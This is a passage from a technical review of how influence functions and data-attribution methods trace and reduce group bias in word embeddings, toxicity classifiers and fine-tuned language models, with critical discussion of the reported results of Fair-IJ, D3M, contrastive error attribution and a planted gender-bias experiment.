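A positive value means the science words are closer to the male words than the arts words are. This measure is already smooth, so it needs no substitute. The "differential bias" of a document is its leave-one-out effect on B.

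Brunet and colleagues estimated this for every document by applying influence functions to GloVe, which learns word vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. They treated some of GloVe's parameters as constants. This splits the Hessian into a small separate block for each word, so they had to calculate new vectors only for the few words in the bias test.

Retraining confirmed the estimates of how removing documents would change the bias. The effect of a single document was too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs, so the researchers removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents and trained several new embeddings for each set. The predicted and actual changes in bias correlated with an r² of at least 0.985. Only 2 of 36 randomly chosen sets changed the bias significantly, compared with 38 of 40 sets chosen by score. On Simple English Wikipedia, removing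 the 10 documents with the highest scores cut the bias by 40%, while removing 10 chosen by a simpler method based on word counts cut it by 4%.

The effects also carried over to a different algorithm. Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 highest-scoring *New York Times* articles, less than 1% of the collection, and trained word2vec embeddings on the rest. The bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

The articles that increased the bias most were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, almost all men. Articles that reduced the bias included interviews with women scientists and a report on unequal pay in astronomy. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms. A few seemed to have the wrong sign, such as an events guide that mentioned a women-in-science group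 but raised the bias.

Part of the effect came from a weakness in the test. Many influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Rare words appear in few contexts, so a few documents can change their vectors a lot, and the test weights them the same as common words. This helps explain how removing 0.07% of the *New York Times* articles could reverse the measured bias. The result is strong evidence that influence scores can predict changes in a bias measure. However, GloVe is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, and the test measures word associations rather than errors about people.

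### What it means for an example to drive a bias

An accurate obituary of a male astronomer can raise a bias score without containing any prejudice. Saying that it "drives" the bias means that the bias would be smaller without it. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) measures this effect as causal responsibility, the relative change in bias after removing a set of examples and retraining. If the prediction for the 20 examples like A is right, their responsibility is 0.014/0.12, or about 12%.

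These percentages need not add up to 100%, because near-duplicates can each have a responsibility close to zero. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, and so do their fairness influences. Unless every influence score is zero, any training set will therefore have some examples with positive scores, even if the model has only a tiny gap, so finding such examples doesn't show that the data are biased.

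An example's estimated influence on the gap also depends on what the example is compared with. Yao and Liu consider what would happen if it were removed or had a different label, group or features. Changing only the recorded group makes no difference if the model never receives that information, so they generate a new version of the example to represent the other group. The estimate then depends on how realistic that version is.

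Three toxicity examples show how fairness influence differs from offensiveness and from mislabelling. For a two-class model with the usual loss, the gradient is (p − y)∇s, where s is the log-odds of "toxic" and y is 1 for a toxic label and 0 for a harmless one. The fairness influence then splits into two factors:

$$I_G(z_i) = (y_i - p_i)\,c_i, \qquad c_i = \nabla G^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla s(x_i)$$

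The first factor is the push the label gives to the model's score for this text. The second, c, is how an upward push changes the gap. Suppose the classifier flags harmless comments about a religion too often, as in the 12-point example. The values of p and c below are invented.

| Training comment | Label | p | c | Fairness influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur against followers of the religion | Harmless (wrong) | 0.9 | +1 | −0.9 |
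| Abuse that names the religion | Toxic (right) | 0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |
| A remark about the weather | Harmless (right) | 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.05 |

The religious slur is mislabeled as harmless, but it narrows the false-positive gap. Training on it lowers the abuse scores of similar texts, including harmless ones about the same religion. Deleting the slur or correcting its label would therefore widen the gap. Keeping it makes the classifier more likely to miss real abuse, which the false-positive gap doesn't measure.

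The abusive comment is correctly labelled but still widens the gap, because it strengthens the association between the religion's name and toxicity. Deleting it is one possible remedy, but the classifier needs such comments to recognise this kind of abuse. The comment's influence depends on the rest of the training data, so it might have little effect on the gap if the training set contained more harmless comments about the religion.

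The weather comment has no connection to religion. Training on it lowers the scores of other harmless comments, which already have the lower false-positive rate. Its influence is small, but a dataset can contain thousands of such comments. Deleting them would narrow the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone else.

A wrong label can also widen the gap. If "I belong to this religion" is labeled toxic, with p = 0.3 and c = +1, its fairness influence is +0.7, more than three times that of the abusive comment. In this case, correcting the label would also narrow the gap.

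### Finding label errors

Influence scores can also help find mislabelled examples, but they then usually measure influence on something other than the gap between groups. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) averages each training example's influence over the test examples that the model gets wrong. If the model misses many slurs, a slur labelled harmless in the training data should rank high by this average, even though it narrows the false-positive gap.

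Adebayo and colleagues distinguish the influence of an example from the influence of its label. In the two-factor formula, the label's influence is c alone, because changing y from 0 to 1 changes the gap by about c/n. The distinction matters for mislabelled examples that the model has memorised, because their p is close to the wrong label and their scores are therefore near zero even when c is large.

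In the experiments, 10 to 30% of the training labels were flipped at random, and each ranking method was judged by how many of its 50 highest-ranked examples had flipped labels. The datasets included CivilComments, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Ranking by influence on calibration did 10 to 40% better than the alternatives, which included ranking by training loss. However, the target was a group's calibration error rather than a gap between groups. The label errors were also random, whereas real raters may repeatedly make the same kind of mistake about one group.

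Yao and Liu tested whether wrong labels cause unfairness. Changing the labels with the highest scores improved fairness on their three real datasets, but not on their correctly labelled synthetic data. When they added label errors to the synthetic data, changing labels became more effective. Mislabelling is therefore one cause of unfairness, but a gap can exist without it.

### Counting words and editing documents

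Simple word counts in the training data are not a reliable substitute for tracing influence. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examines stories that OLMo 3, an open family of language models, wrote about people in various occupations. When the prompt left the person's gender open, the models wrote about women more often than US employment figures would predict, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. The fine-tuning data contained only 7.7% more female than male words, too small a surplus to explain the difference.

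Another option is to test a suspected cause directly by editing documents and training on the new version, as *Rewriting History* (2025) does. To study why models handle pronouns better when the pronouns match a profession's gender stereotype, it swaps the gender of pronouns in documents that mention the profession. This tests a single explanation, the co-occurrence of words, across many documents at once. Fairness influence doesn't require a hypothesis in advance, but a high score doesn't show which feature of the text is responsible.

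### Influence through the loss and through a fairness constraint

The models so far learned only from the ordinary loss. A developer can also penalise unfairness during training by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) + \lambda\,\phi(\theta)$$

where φ is a smooth measure of the gap and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Wang and Liu worked out how one example influences such a model. Their method requires a φ that is an average of separate terms, one per example. For demographic parity they use

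$$\phi(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, s(x_i;\theta)$$

with α = +1 for the group that has the higher total score and α = −1 for the other. This expression doesn't divide by the size of each group, so it measures a difference between averages only if the groups are equally large.

They approximate the deletion of an example by undoing one step of gradient descent on it, with step size η. In the notation used here, the log-odds for another text xⱼ change by

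$$\Delta s(x_j) \approx \frac{\eta}{n}\,\nabla s(x_j)^{\top}\nabla s(x_i)\Big[\underbrace{(p_i - y_i)}_{\text{through the loss}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\alpha_i}_{\text{through the constraint}}\Big]$$

The two influences can oppose each other. For the correctly labelled abusive comment, p − y is −0.2, so the loss pushes its score up. If the model gives comments about the religion higher scores overall, α is +1 and the penalty pushes the score down. With λ = 0.2 the two cancel, so the comment does not change the model. A penalty on the false-positive gap would avoid this conflict because α would then be zero for all toxic comments.

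The fairness score of Wang, Wang and Liu keeps only the influence through the constraint and adds up its effect on φ:

$$S_i = \lambda\,\frac{\eta}{n}\,\alpha_i\,\nabla\phi^{\top}\nabla s(x_i)$$

Unlike the signed score, this score leaves out the curvature and uses α in place of y − p, so the example's label doesn't appear in it. Given the same trained model, two copies of a comment with opposite labels get the same score. Wang, Wang and Liu then rank examples by the score's absolute value, which also removes the sign of α. The ranking depends on the text and the model, but not directly on the example's own label or group.

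In one method, a large absolute score means that penalising the example has a strong effect on the gap. This method discards the examples with the smallest absolute scores and retrains with the penalty still switched on. It has also been tried on Jigsaw comments. Sattigeri and colleagues instead discard the examples with the largest positive scores, and their method doesn't need a penalty. If both methods gave the same scores and the largest absolute score was positive, the first method would discard that example last, while the second would discard it first, so an experiment that supports one rule is not evidence for the other.

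Wang, Wang and Liu justify their rule with a simple theoretical case in which each example is a single number, the model predicts "positive" above zero, and group 1 tends to have higher values than group 0 within each class. The examples nearest to zero have the smallest absolute scores. They argue that giving these less weight removes more negative examples from group 1 than positive examples from group 0, which raises the threshold and narrows the gap. The direction of this shift is doubtful, because removing negative examples near the threshold normally lowers it, so that the classifier predicts "positive" more often. The support for the rule is therefore mainly experimental.

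A later method estimates how deleting a training example affects a model that has to satisfy fairness constraints. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) compares it with TRAK, TracIn and random selection on an image classifier with a limit on differences between racial groups. When the classifier was retrained without the 10% of examples that each method ranked as most harmful, the new method's deletions changed the loss the most. Ignoring the constraint can therefore make influence estimates worse. But the experiment measured the loss on only one misclassified image, so it doesn't show whether the method finds the examples that widen a gap between groups.

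## Removing examples from the training of toxicity classifiers

The simplest use of fairness influence is to delete the training examples with the highest positive scores. Fair-IJ (fair infinitesimal jackknife), which Sattigeri and colleagues published in 2022, does this without retraining the model. It estimates how the weights would change without those examples and makes that change directly. The developer needs the finished model, its training data and a validation set with group labels, but the edited classifier runs without group labels.

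### How Fair-IJ works

1. Calculate the gradient of the smooth gap G on the validation set.
2. Multiply this gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives r = H⁻¹∇G.
3. Score every training example by the negative dot product of its own gradient with r. This is its fairness influence.
4. Rank the examples with positive scores. For a candidate number k, shift the weights as if the top k were missing:

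$$\theta_k = \hat{\theta} + \frac{s}{n}\, H^{-1} \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

5. Repeat step 4 for different values of k and s, and keep the model with the smallest gap on the validation set.

Step 2 takes one inverse-Hessian product. The edit takes one more for each value of k, because the developer can sum the gradients of the dropped examples before multiplying by the inverse Hessian. Step 4 has a plus sign because training on an example moves the weights against its gradient, and the edit reverses that move.

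The factor s corrects the scale of the Hessian estimate. Sattigeri and colleagues tried seven values of s from 0.01 to 10, and 40 values of k from 0 to 2,000. Testing all 280 combinations takes little compute because it only requires running the edited models on the validation set.

To avoid storing the Hessian, they approximate it from the training gradients and process the examples one at a time. A running vector v starts as ∇G and ends as an estimate of H⁻¹∇G:

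$$v_{j+1} = v_j - u_j\,\frac{\nabla \ell(z_{j+1})^{\top} v_j}{n + \nabla \ell(z_{j+1})^{\top} u_j}$$

The vector u is a second running vector, which should equal the current inverse Hessian times the gradient of the next example. Calculating u exactly would require the full matrix, so Sattigeri and colleagues update it by the same rule as v, which assumes that consecutive examples have similar gradients. That assumption is doubtful for toxicity data, because toxic and harmless comments push the model's toxicity score in opposite directions. In a test on 10,000 artificial data points with very small networks, the scores calculated with this approximation matched exact ones well after rescaling.

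The size of the edit is also uncertain. With an exact Hessian and s = 1, step 4 is the influence-function estimate for deleting k examples. However, the paper's formula omits the factor 1/n that its definition of the training loss requires. Since the search also picks whichever s gives the smallest gap, the edited model may differ considerably from one retrained without those k examples.

### The proposition behind the deletions

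Sattigeri and colleagues justify dropping examples with positive scores by a short proof. Give each example a weight wᵢ of 1 if it stays in the training set and 0 if it goes. In the notation used here, the linear estimate of the gap is

$$\bar{G}(w) = G(\hat{\theta}) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_G(z_i)\,(w_i - 1)$$

According to the proposition, this estimate is lowest when wᵢ = 0 for every example with a positive score and wᵢ = 1 for all the others. The estimated gap is then no larger than the original one. The proof relies on each example having its own term in the sum, so the best choice for one example doesn't depend on the rest. Dropping an example subtracts I_G(zᵢ)/n from the estimate, which lowers it only when the score is positive.

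This separation is also the main assumption. It requires that the effects of removing individual examples add up, and that the gap changes linearly with the weights. Both assumptions are reasonable when removing a few examples out of many thousands. But because the scores sum to zero at an exact minimum of the training loss, a large part of the training set can have positive scores, and removing all of it would be a drastic change.

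The linear estimate can also fall below zero, though a real gap can't. Under the proposition, a negative estimate would count as better than zero, even though the classifier would then treat the other group worse.

Sattigeri and colleagues found that dropping only the k highest-scoring examples worked better than dropping every example with a positive score, so they choose k on the validation set. The linear estimate still supports ranking examples by score, because for a fixed k, dropping any other k examples would not give a lower estimate.

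The proposition does not take accuracy into account. A variant of the method removes an example only if that example raises both the gap and the validation loss, but this brought no consistent benefit in early experiments.

### Results on CivilComments

The main experiment on text used 269,038 CivilComments texts for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing, and compared comments that mention Muslims with all other comments. Sattigeri and colleagues left BERT's original weights unchanged and trained only a small addition. This was a linear layer on top of BERT in one version and a non-linear head with several layers in another. A third version used prompt tuning, which adds 4, 8 or 10 artificial tokens to every comment and learns the numbers that represent them.

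They compared Fair-IJ with standard training and with gap regularisation, which penalises the smooth gap during training with strength λ. The table gives their main results, with λ = 1. Fair-IJ and gap regularisation produce a separate model for each type of gap, so each gap has its own column for balanced accuracy.

| Trained part | Method | Equalised odds gap | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Balanced accuracy |
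|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Standard training | 0.314 | 57.3% | 0.246 | 58.4% |
| Linear head | Gap regularisation | 0.133 | 57.9% | 0.185 | 57.5% |
| Linear head | Fair-IJ | 0.125 | 58.6% | 0.011 | 57.1% |
| Non-linear head | Standard training | 0.326 | 59.3% | 0.261 | 59.3% |
| Non-linear head | Gap regularisation | 0.144 | 59.1% | 0.054 | 58.2% |
| Non-linear head | Fair-IJ | 0.126 | 59.8% | 0.008 | 58.6% |
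| 4 prompt tokens | Standard training | 0.360 | 57.5% | 0.268 | 57.5% |
| 4 prompt tokens | Fair-IJ | 0.102 | 56.0% | 0.042 | 55.2% |
| 8 prompt tokens | Standard training | 0.317 | 58.2% | 0.254 | 58.2% |
| 8 prompt tokens | Fair-IJ | 0.113 | 56.5% | 0.071 | 56.4% |
| 10 prompt tokens | Standard training | 0.348 | 58.3% | 0.234 | 58.3% |
| 10 prompt tokens | Fair-IJ | 0.110 | 57.2% | 0.089 | 56.6% |

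With the linear head, Fair-IJ cut the equalised odds gap by 60% and the demographic parity gap by more than 95%. The search never dropped more than 2,000 comments, or 0.7% of the training set.

The linear head's balanced accuracy rises by 0.2 points in the equalised odds comparison, from 58.4% to 58.6%, if the paper's appendix is right about standard training. That is about as much as the results varied between random seeds. The paper elsewhere gives 57.3% for standard training in this comparison, which would make the gain larger. But standard training produces the same model whichever gap the researchers measure afterwards, so its balanced accuracy should be the same in both comparisons, as it is in the appendix.

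Fair-IJ has a clear advantage over gap regularisation only for demographic parity. For equalised odds with the linear head, the two methods differ by 0.008, which is less than the typical variation between seeds. For demographic parity, the gap under gap regularisation is 0.185 in the main table but 0.071 in the appendix. Fair-IJ's gap of 0.011 is lower than both, but its advantage is much smaller with the appendix figure.

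Sattigeri and colleagues also tuned Fair-IJ more than gap regularisation. They tried only two strengths of gap regularisation, and raising λ from 0.2 to 1 cut the linear head's parity gap from 0.149 to 0.071. A stronger penalty might have reduced it further.

Prompt tuning gave less stable results. Fair-IJ lowered balanced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points, and with four tokens the parity gap averaged 0.042 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.060. With T5, a larger language model, Fair-IJ cut the equalised odds gap from about 0.15 to between 0.019 and 0.027, but balanced accuracy fell more, from 59–60% to between 52.6% and 54.5%.

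### How useful the edited classifiers are

Every balanced accuracy in these experiments is below 60%, where 50% is chance. At 58.4%, the classifier flags a share of toxic comments only 16.8 points higher than its share of harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless comments, it would catch about 18% of toxic ones. For the T5 model, at 52.6%, the difference is 5.2 points. A classifier that flags almost nothing has a small gap regardless of its training data, so the reductions are hard to interpret.

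The DistilBERT model in *WILDS*, trained with balanced losses, was a better classifier than those in the Fair-IJ experiments. Its balanced accuracy on comments mentioning Muslims was 76.4%, calculated from the accuracies in the first section. The Fair-IJ scores are probably low partly because the losses weren't balanced in this way. Without such balancing, a model trained mostly on harmless comments rarely predicts "toxic".

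A demographic parity gap of 0.011 isn't clearly desirable here either. Comments mentioning Muslims are toxic so much more often than the rest that even a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of more than 0.1. Flagging both groups almost equally often means missing more toxic comments that mention Muslims, wrongly flagging more of the other comments, or both. The equalised odds results are a better guide to whether the classifier treats similar comments alike.

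The experiments also tested influence scores under easy conditions. BERT has about 110 million weights, but the linear head has at most about 1,500, and its training loss has a single minimum (apart from directions that don't affect the predictions), which is close to what the derivation of the influence function assumes. A fully fine-tuned model can also change how it represents the comments, and these results don't show whether Fair-IJ would work on such a model.

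Sattigeri and colleagues did not retrain any of the text classifiers without the dropped comments, and they did not include a baseline that removed comments at random. Another useful control would be to ignore the training comments and move the weights along −H⁻¹∇G, with the same search over step sizes. If that narrowed the gap as much, the result would show that a small edit to the weights can make the classifier fairer, but not that particular comments caused the problem.

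### Retraining with a random-removal baseline

In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) deleted the training examples with the most harmful influence on demographic parity and retrained the classifier. They then compared it with a classifier trained after the same number of random deletions.

Their text dataset, which they call Jigsaw Toxicity, had 18,000 training texts and 6,000 each for validation and testing. The sensitive attribute was ethnicity, divided into Black and other. MiniLM, a small language model that they left unchanged, turned each text into 384 numbers, which a logistic regression used to classify it. They removed up to 900 texts, 5% of the training set.

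Deleting training examples by influence narrowed the gap on the test set, while deleting them at random did not. The same happened when a small neural network replaced the logistic regression, and when the gap was measured only among toxic texts. Chhabra and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no numbers for the text data. Across the study's four datasets, the benefit was clearest where the original gap was large.

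This is better evidence than the Fair-IJ experiment that the scores can find useful examples to remove. But this experiment also trained only a classifier on top of fixed text representations. For the neural network, Chhabra and colleagues calculated the scores with a linear model, so that experiment tests whether scores from one model carry over to another. They also checked the scores against leave-one-out retraining and found a rank correlation of 0.99, but they used only 150 artificial data points.

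Results are less consistent on other datasets. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) compares several ways of ranking tabular examples for removal, including a random order. Deletion by influence functions worked well on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, but poorly on COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, and on a German credit dataset. A method based on Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing credit among contributors, improved fairness more consistently and needed to remove only about 5% of the COMPAS data and 10% of the German data. So a positive result for influence scores on one dataset may not carry over to another, even when the datasets are small and simple.

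### Pruning followed by a fairness constraint

Wang, Wang and Liu removed far more data. Their "Jigsaw" comments came from CivilComments. They used race as the sensitive attribute and left out comments without race annotations. BERT turned each comment into 768 numbers, which a two-layer network classified.

They compared three rules for choosing what to remove:

- **Random pruning** removes comments at random.
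- **Pruning by fairness**, their own rule, starts with the comments whose fairness scores are closest to zero.
- **Pruning by accuracy** starts with the comments that have the largest absolute influence on the loss.

Wang, Wang and Liu computed the scores with a model trained on the full dataset. After pruning, they trained a new classifier on the remaining comments with a penalty on the demographic parity gap. They used this penalty with all three pruning rules, so a smaller gap than under standard training could come from the penalty, the pruning or both.

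The most informative comparison is with the same penalty applied to the full dataset. In their plot of accuracy against the gap, pruning by fairness performed much like the penalty alone, although its results varied less between runs, so the penalty may account for most of the improvement on these comments. They did not include a classifier trained on the pruned comments without a penalty, which would show the effect of pruning by itself.

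Pruning by fairness also stopped working when less than 20% of the data remained. The classifier no longer made informative predictions, so a small parity gap would not count as a success. A classifier trained on a random subset of that size was also uninformative, whereas pruning by accuracy kept accuracy fairly high even after large removals. Wang, Wang and Liu warn that a fair classifier can have considerable drawbacks in this application.

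The choice of examples made more difference on the Adult data. Models trained on randomly pruned data still had a large gap, even with the same penalty in training. Pruning by fairness reduced the gap substantially once less than 40% of the data remained. Its accuracy was similar to that of pruning by accuracy until about 20% remained. Below 10%, the gap became unusually large. Pruning by fairness was therefore useful on Adult when between 20% and 40% of the data remained.

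Pruning may also work partly by changing how many examples each group has. In an experiment on face photographs, 17 of the 20 images with the lowest scores showed men, while the 20 with the highest scores were almost evenly split. Pruning by fairness would therefore remove mostly photographs of men at first. To separate this effect from the value of the individual scores, a random baseline would need to remove as many examples from each group as pruning does.

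Wang, Wang and Liu also tested how well their formula predicts changes in a model's output. On Adult, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation close to 1 across 1,000 pairs of training and test examples. But each test made only one training update, a much smaller change than retraining on a fifth of the data.

### D3M: helping the worst-served group

*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) introduces D3M (Data Debiasing with Datamodels). The method aims to raise accuracy for the worst-performing group rather than narrow the accuracy gap between groups, which can shrink because accuracy falls for the better-served group. It needs group labels only for the validation set. In a task where the model judges age from photographs, one of the groups is "old women".

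D3M first uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects the log-odds of the correct answer on each validation example. Averaging these effects within group g gives τ(g)ᵢ, the estimated benefit of training example i to that group. The method then combines the groups into one "group alignment score":

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\beta \ell_g}}$$

Here ℓ_g is the original model's average loss on group g, and the constant β controls how much more the groups with higher losses count. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and as β grows the score depends increasingly on the group with the highest loss alone. Jain and colleagues use β = 1 throughout. They argue that focusing on a single group is a poor choice when the model does badly on several.

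Suppose there are two groups, with losses of 1.2 and 0.2. At β = 1 their shares of the score are 73% and 27%. A training example with an effect of −0.3 on the first group and +0.5 on the second then has a score of

$$0.73 \times (-0.3) + 0.27 \times 0.5 \approx -0.08$$

D3M would remove this example, even though it helps the second group more than it hurts the first. With equal shares, the score would be +0.1 and D3M would keep the example. The signs are the reverse of those for fairness influence, so a negative score here marks a harmful example.

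The last step is to delete every example with a negative score and retrain. A developer can instead choose how many examples to delete by testing worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Jain and colleagues found that deleting every example with a negative score tends to remove slightly too many. The estimates require a lot of compute because they average TRAK over 100 trained models. At ten minutes per model, training alone would take about 17 hours.

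One test of D3M used a model that classified people in photographs as young or old. The training set had about 40,000 images in the majority groups, young women and old men, and 10,000 in the minority groups. D3M raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% and did much better than deleting the same number of images at random. It removed about 10,000 images, compared with the 30,000 needed to make the groups equal in size. That is still a fifth of the training set, so the harm came from many examples rather than a few outliers.

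Many of the worst-scoring images were mislabelled. For instance, some people labelled as young with grey hair were platinum blond. Deleting every image in the five worst categories of this kind, without using scores for individual images, raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Deleting recognisable types of images therefore achieved much of the improvement, and a developer could inspect those images before deleting them.

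### D3M on text

The only text experiment that Jain and colleagues report uses MultiNLI, not toxicity data. For each pair of sentences in MultiNLI, a model has to judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as evidence of a contradiction. Each group combines a correct answer with the presence or absence of negation words.

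The table compares D3M with other methods by the group labels they need.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 67.2% |
| Auto-D3M | None | 75.0% |
| Just Train Twice (repeats examples the first model got wrong) | Validation set | 72.6% |
| DFR (refits the last layer on balanced validation data) | Validation set | 74.7% |
| D3M | Validation set | 76.0% |
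| Equal group sizes by deletion | Training and validation sets | 67.8% |
| GroupDRO (minimises the worst group's loss during training) | Training and validation sets | 77.7% |

D3M gained 8.8 points over standard training and came within 1.7 points of GroupDRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. The appendix gives a slightly lower figure for D3M, 75.5%. The average accuracy across groups rose from 80.9% to 81.5%, so the improvement did not come from greatly reducing accuracy on the other groups.

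Deleting examples until all groups were the same size barely helped (67.8%) and cut the average across groups to 73.6%. This suggests that the choice of examples matters on MultiNLI and that group size alone doesn't explain the problem. But balancing may also have removed a different number of examples than D3M did, and Jain and colleagues show the effect of random removal only for the face images.

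Auto-D3M uses no group labels. To identify validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training set, it finds the main direction in which the examples' TRAK scores vary and splits the examples along it. On MultiNLI, however, the researchers inspected the possible directions and chose one that separated sentences with and without negation. They already knew which bias they were looking for, so the 75.0% result doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown bias in text by itself.

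Negation words are also a simpler target than mentions of a religion or an ethnic group, because there are few of them and the dataset's labels don't depend on how raters feel about the people in the sentence. If the validation labels in toxicity data are biased, D3M would treat them as correct and could delete the comments that would have countered the bias.

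## Tracing biased answers of large language models to fine-tuning examples

A toxicity classifier returns a score for each class, but a chat model writes its answer one token at a time, so bias can appear in the wording. For example, the model may call a woman a nurse and a man with the same biography a physician. Researchers must decide which answers count as biased before they can calculate an error rate. They therefore usually collect a set of biased answers and estimate which training examples made them more likely.

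### The likelihood of an answer

A language model gives each token a probability based on the prompt p and the tokens already written. The log-probability of an answer c with T tokens is the sum

$$\log P(c \mid p;\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(c_t \mid p, c_{<t};\theta)$$

The target quantity f is the average of this sum over the biased answers. Since f is smooth, the influence formula applies directly.

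However, f doesn't compare groups. An ordinary biography of a nurse could score highly because it makes the word "nurse" more likely for everyone, which doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. To target that gap, a developer could take the log-odds of "physician" against "nurse" for a man's biography and subtract the same log-odds for that biography rewritten about a woman.

Long answers cause a further problem, because the gradient of f is also a sum over tokens, and in a 100-token answer perhaps one word carries the bias. If all 100 token gradients had the same length and unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between their sum and the gradient of the biased word would be only 0.1. The other 99 tokens would mostly determine which training examples rank highest. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, found that documents with high influence on toxic text often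 contain many common, harmless tokens, such as punctuation and "the". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, also blame noise for the failures of methods based on weight gradients. They instead use the model's activations (the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text) and the gradients with respect to those activations.

### Comparing an answer with its corrected version

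Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, reduce this dilution by comparing an unwanted output ŷ with a corrected version y:

$$f(\theta) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid x;\theta) - \log P(y \mid x;\theta)$$

A training example that makes both versions more likely by the same amount now scores zero. If the two texts are identical up to a certain word, the terms before that word cancel exactly. The later terms cancel only partly, because they follow different words. The correction should therefore change as little as possible, and Ladhak and colleagues create it by editing the model's output.

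This comparison is unnecessary for a two-class classifier, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the other. With free text, a training example can make the correct answer more likely without making the wrong one less likely.

The full method has four steps:

1. Collect a few of the model's errors, between 5 and 20 in the main experiments, and correct them by hand.
2. Starting from the same saved weights, train one copy of the model for a few steps on the corrected outputs and another on the errors.
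3. Score each training example by its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second. A high score means that the example fits the model less well once the errors are corrected.
4. Train a small classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the whole dataset.

Step 3 needs no gradient for individual training examples, which makes it faster than TracIn.

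The first test used BART, an older text-generating model, fine-tuned to summarise news articles. Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in the training summaries, such as replacing "London" with "Belfast" in 1,234 of them, or 0.6% of the data. They scored each method's ranking of the planted errors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and was 0.6% for a random one. For this replacement, the full method scored 96.4%, but only 17.7% without the contrast. TracIn scored 2.1% on its own and 86.8% with the contrast and the classifier added, so much of the gain is possible without replacing TracIn's gradient products.

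They also tried the method on naturally occurring errors. After BART was trained on *New York Times* articles, 18.1% of its summaries named a person who did not appear in the article. The table shows the results of retraining without the examples each method selected. The rule-based filter uses the same software that counted the errors. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary.

| Selection method | Examples removed | Summaries with an invented person | ROUGE-L |
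|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.1% | 44.5 |
| Rule-based filter | 23,000 | 7.1% | 44.9 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.9% | 41.2 |
| Contrastive method | 20,000 | 11.9% | 43.8 |
| Contrastive method | 50,000 | 5.2% | 42.5 |

In another experiment, BART wrote restaurant descriptions from structured data. Five corrected descriptions were enough to reduce its error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%. TracIn reduced it to 5.1%, and handwritten rules reduced it to 1.4%.

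These experiments all measure factual errors rather than bias between groups. Their training data also contained the same kind of error the model made. Ladhak and colleagues warn that removing examples may not help when a model has learned a misleading pattern from clean data. Much of the bias in Bias in Bios is of this type.

### The planted gender-bias experiment

In 2025, Pan and colleagues applied attribution to a gender gap. They took 10,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, each labeled with the person's occupation, and added 150 gender-biased ones. They fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, on the combined set. To find the planted examples, they wrote gender-biased answers to 50 prompts asking for a person's occupation, then ranked the training data by its estimated influence on those answers. They removed the 100 highest-ranked examples and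 retrained the models.

The test used held-out biographies of physicians and measured how often the model answered "physician" rather than "nurse". The gap is the true-positive rate with male wording minus the rate with female wording. For comparison, Pan and colleagues also removed 100 examples chosen using Ada3, a general-purpose tool that represents a text's meaning as a vector.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
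|---|---|---|
| Gap without planted examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gap with 150 planted examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gap after removing 100 by attribution | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Gap after removing 100 by text embeddings | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Planted examples caught by attribution | 61 | 67 |
| Planted examples caught by text embeddings | 50 | 50 |

The last two rows are calculated from the reported precision, the share of the 100 removed examples that were planted. Removing 100 examples at random would catch one or two planted examples on average, so attribution found about 40 times as many as chance would. It still left 89 of the 150 planted examples in Llama's training set and 83 in Gemma's, and it removed 39 and 33 ordinary biographies, respectively.

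The effect on the gap is much less clear. Planting the examples had raised Llama's gap by 0.12, and removing 41% of them lowered it by only 0.02. In Gemma, removing 45% of them reversed the whole increase. If each planted biography contributed equally, the removals should have reversed about 41% of the increase in Llama and about 45% in Gemma.

The results for text embeddings are even harder to explain. Ada3's vectors don't depend on which model is being trained, so filtering with them apparently removed the same 100 biographies from both models' training data. This raised Llama's gap by 0.12 and lowered Gemma's by 0.04. Pan and colleagues suggest that the embeddings mainly reflected topic, so that filtering also removed biographies the model needed to learn the task. But this filter removed only 11 more ordinary biographies from Llama's data than attribution did, out of 10,000. Random variation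 between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation. The 2025 results give a single figure for each gap, with no range across repeated runs and no baseline in which biographies were removed at random. Llama's change from 0.16 to 0.14 is therefore weak evidence that attribution narrowed the gap.

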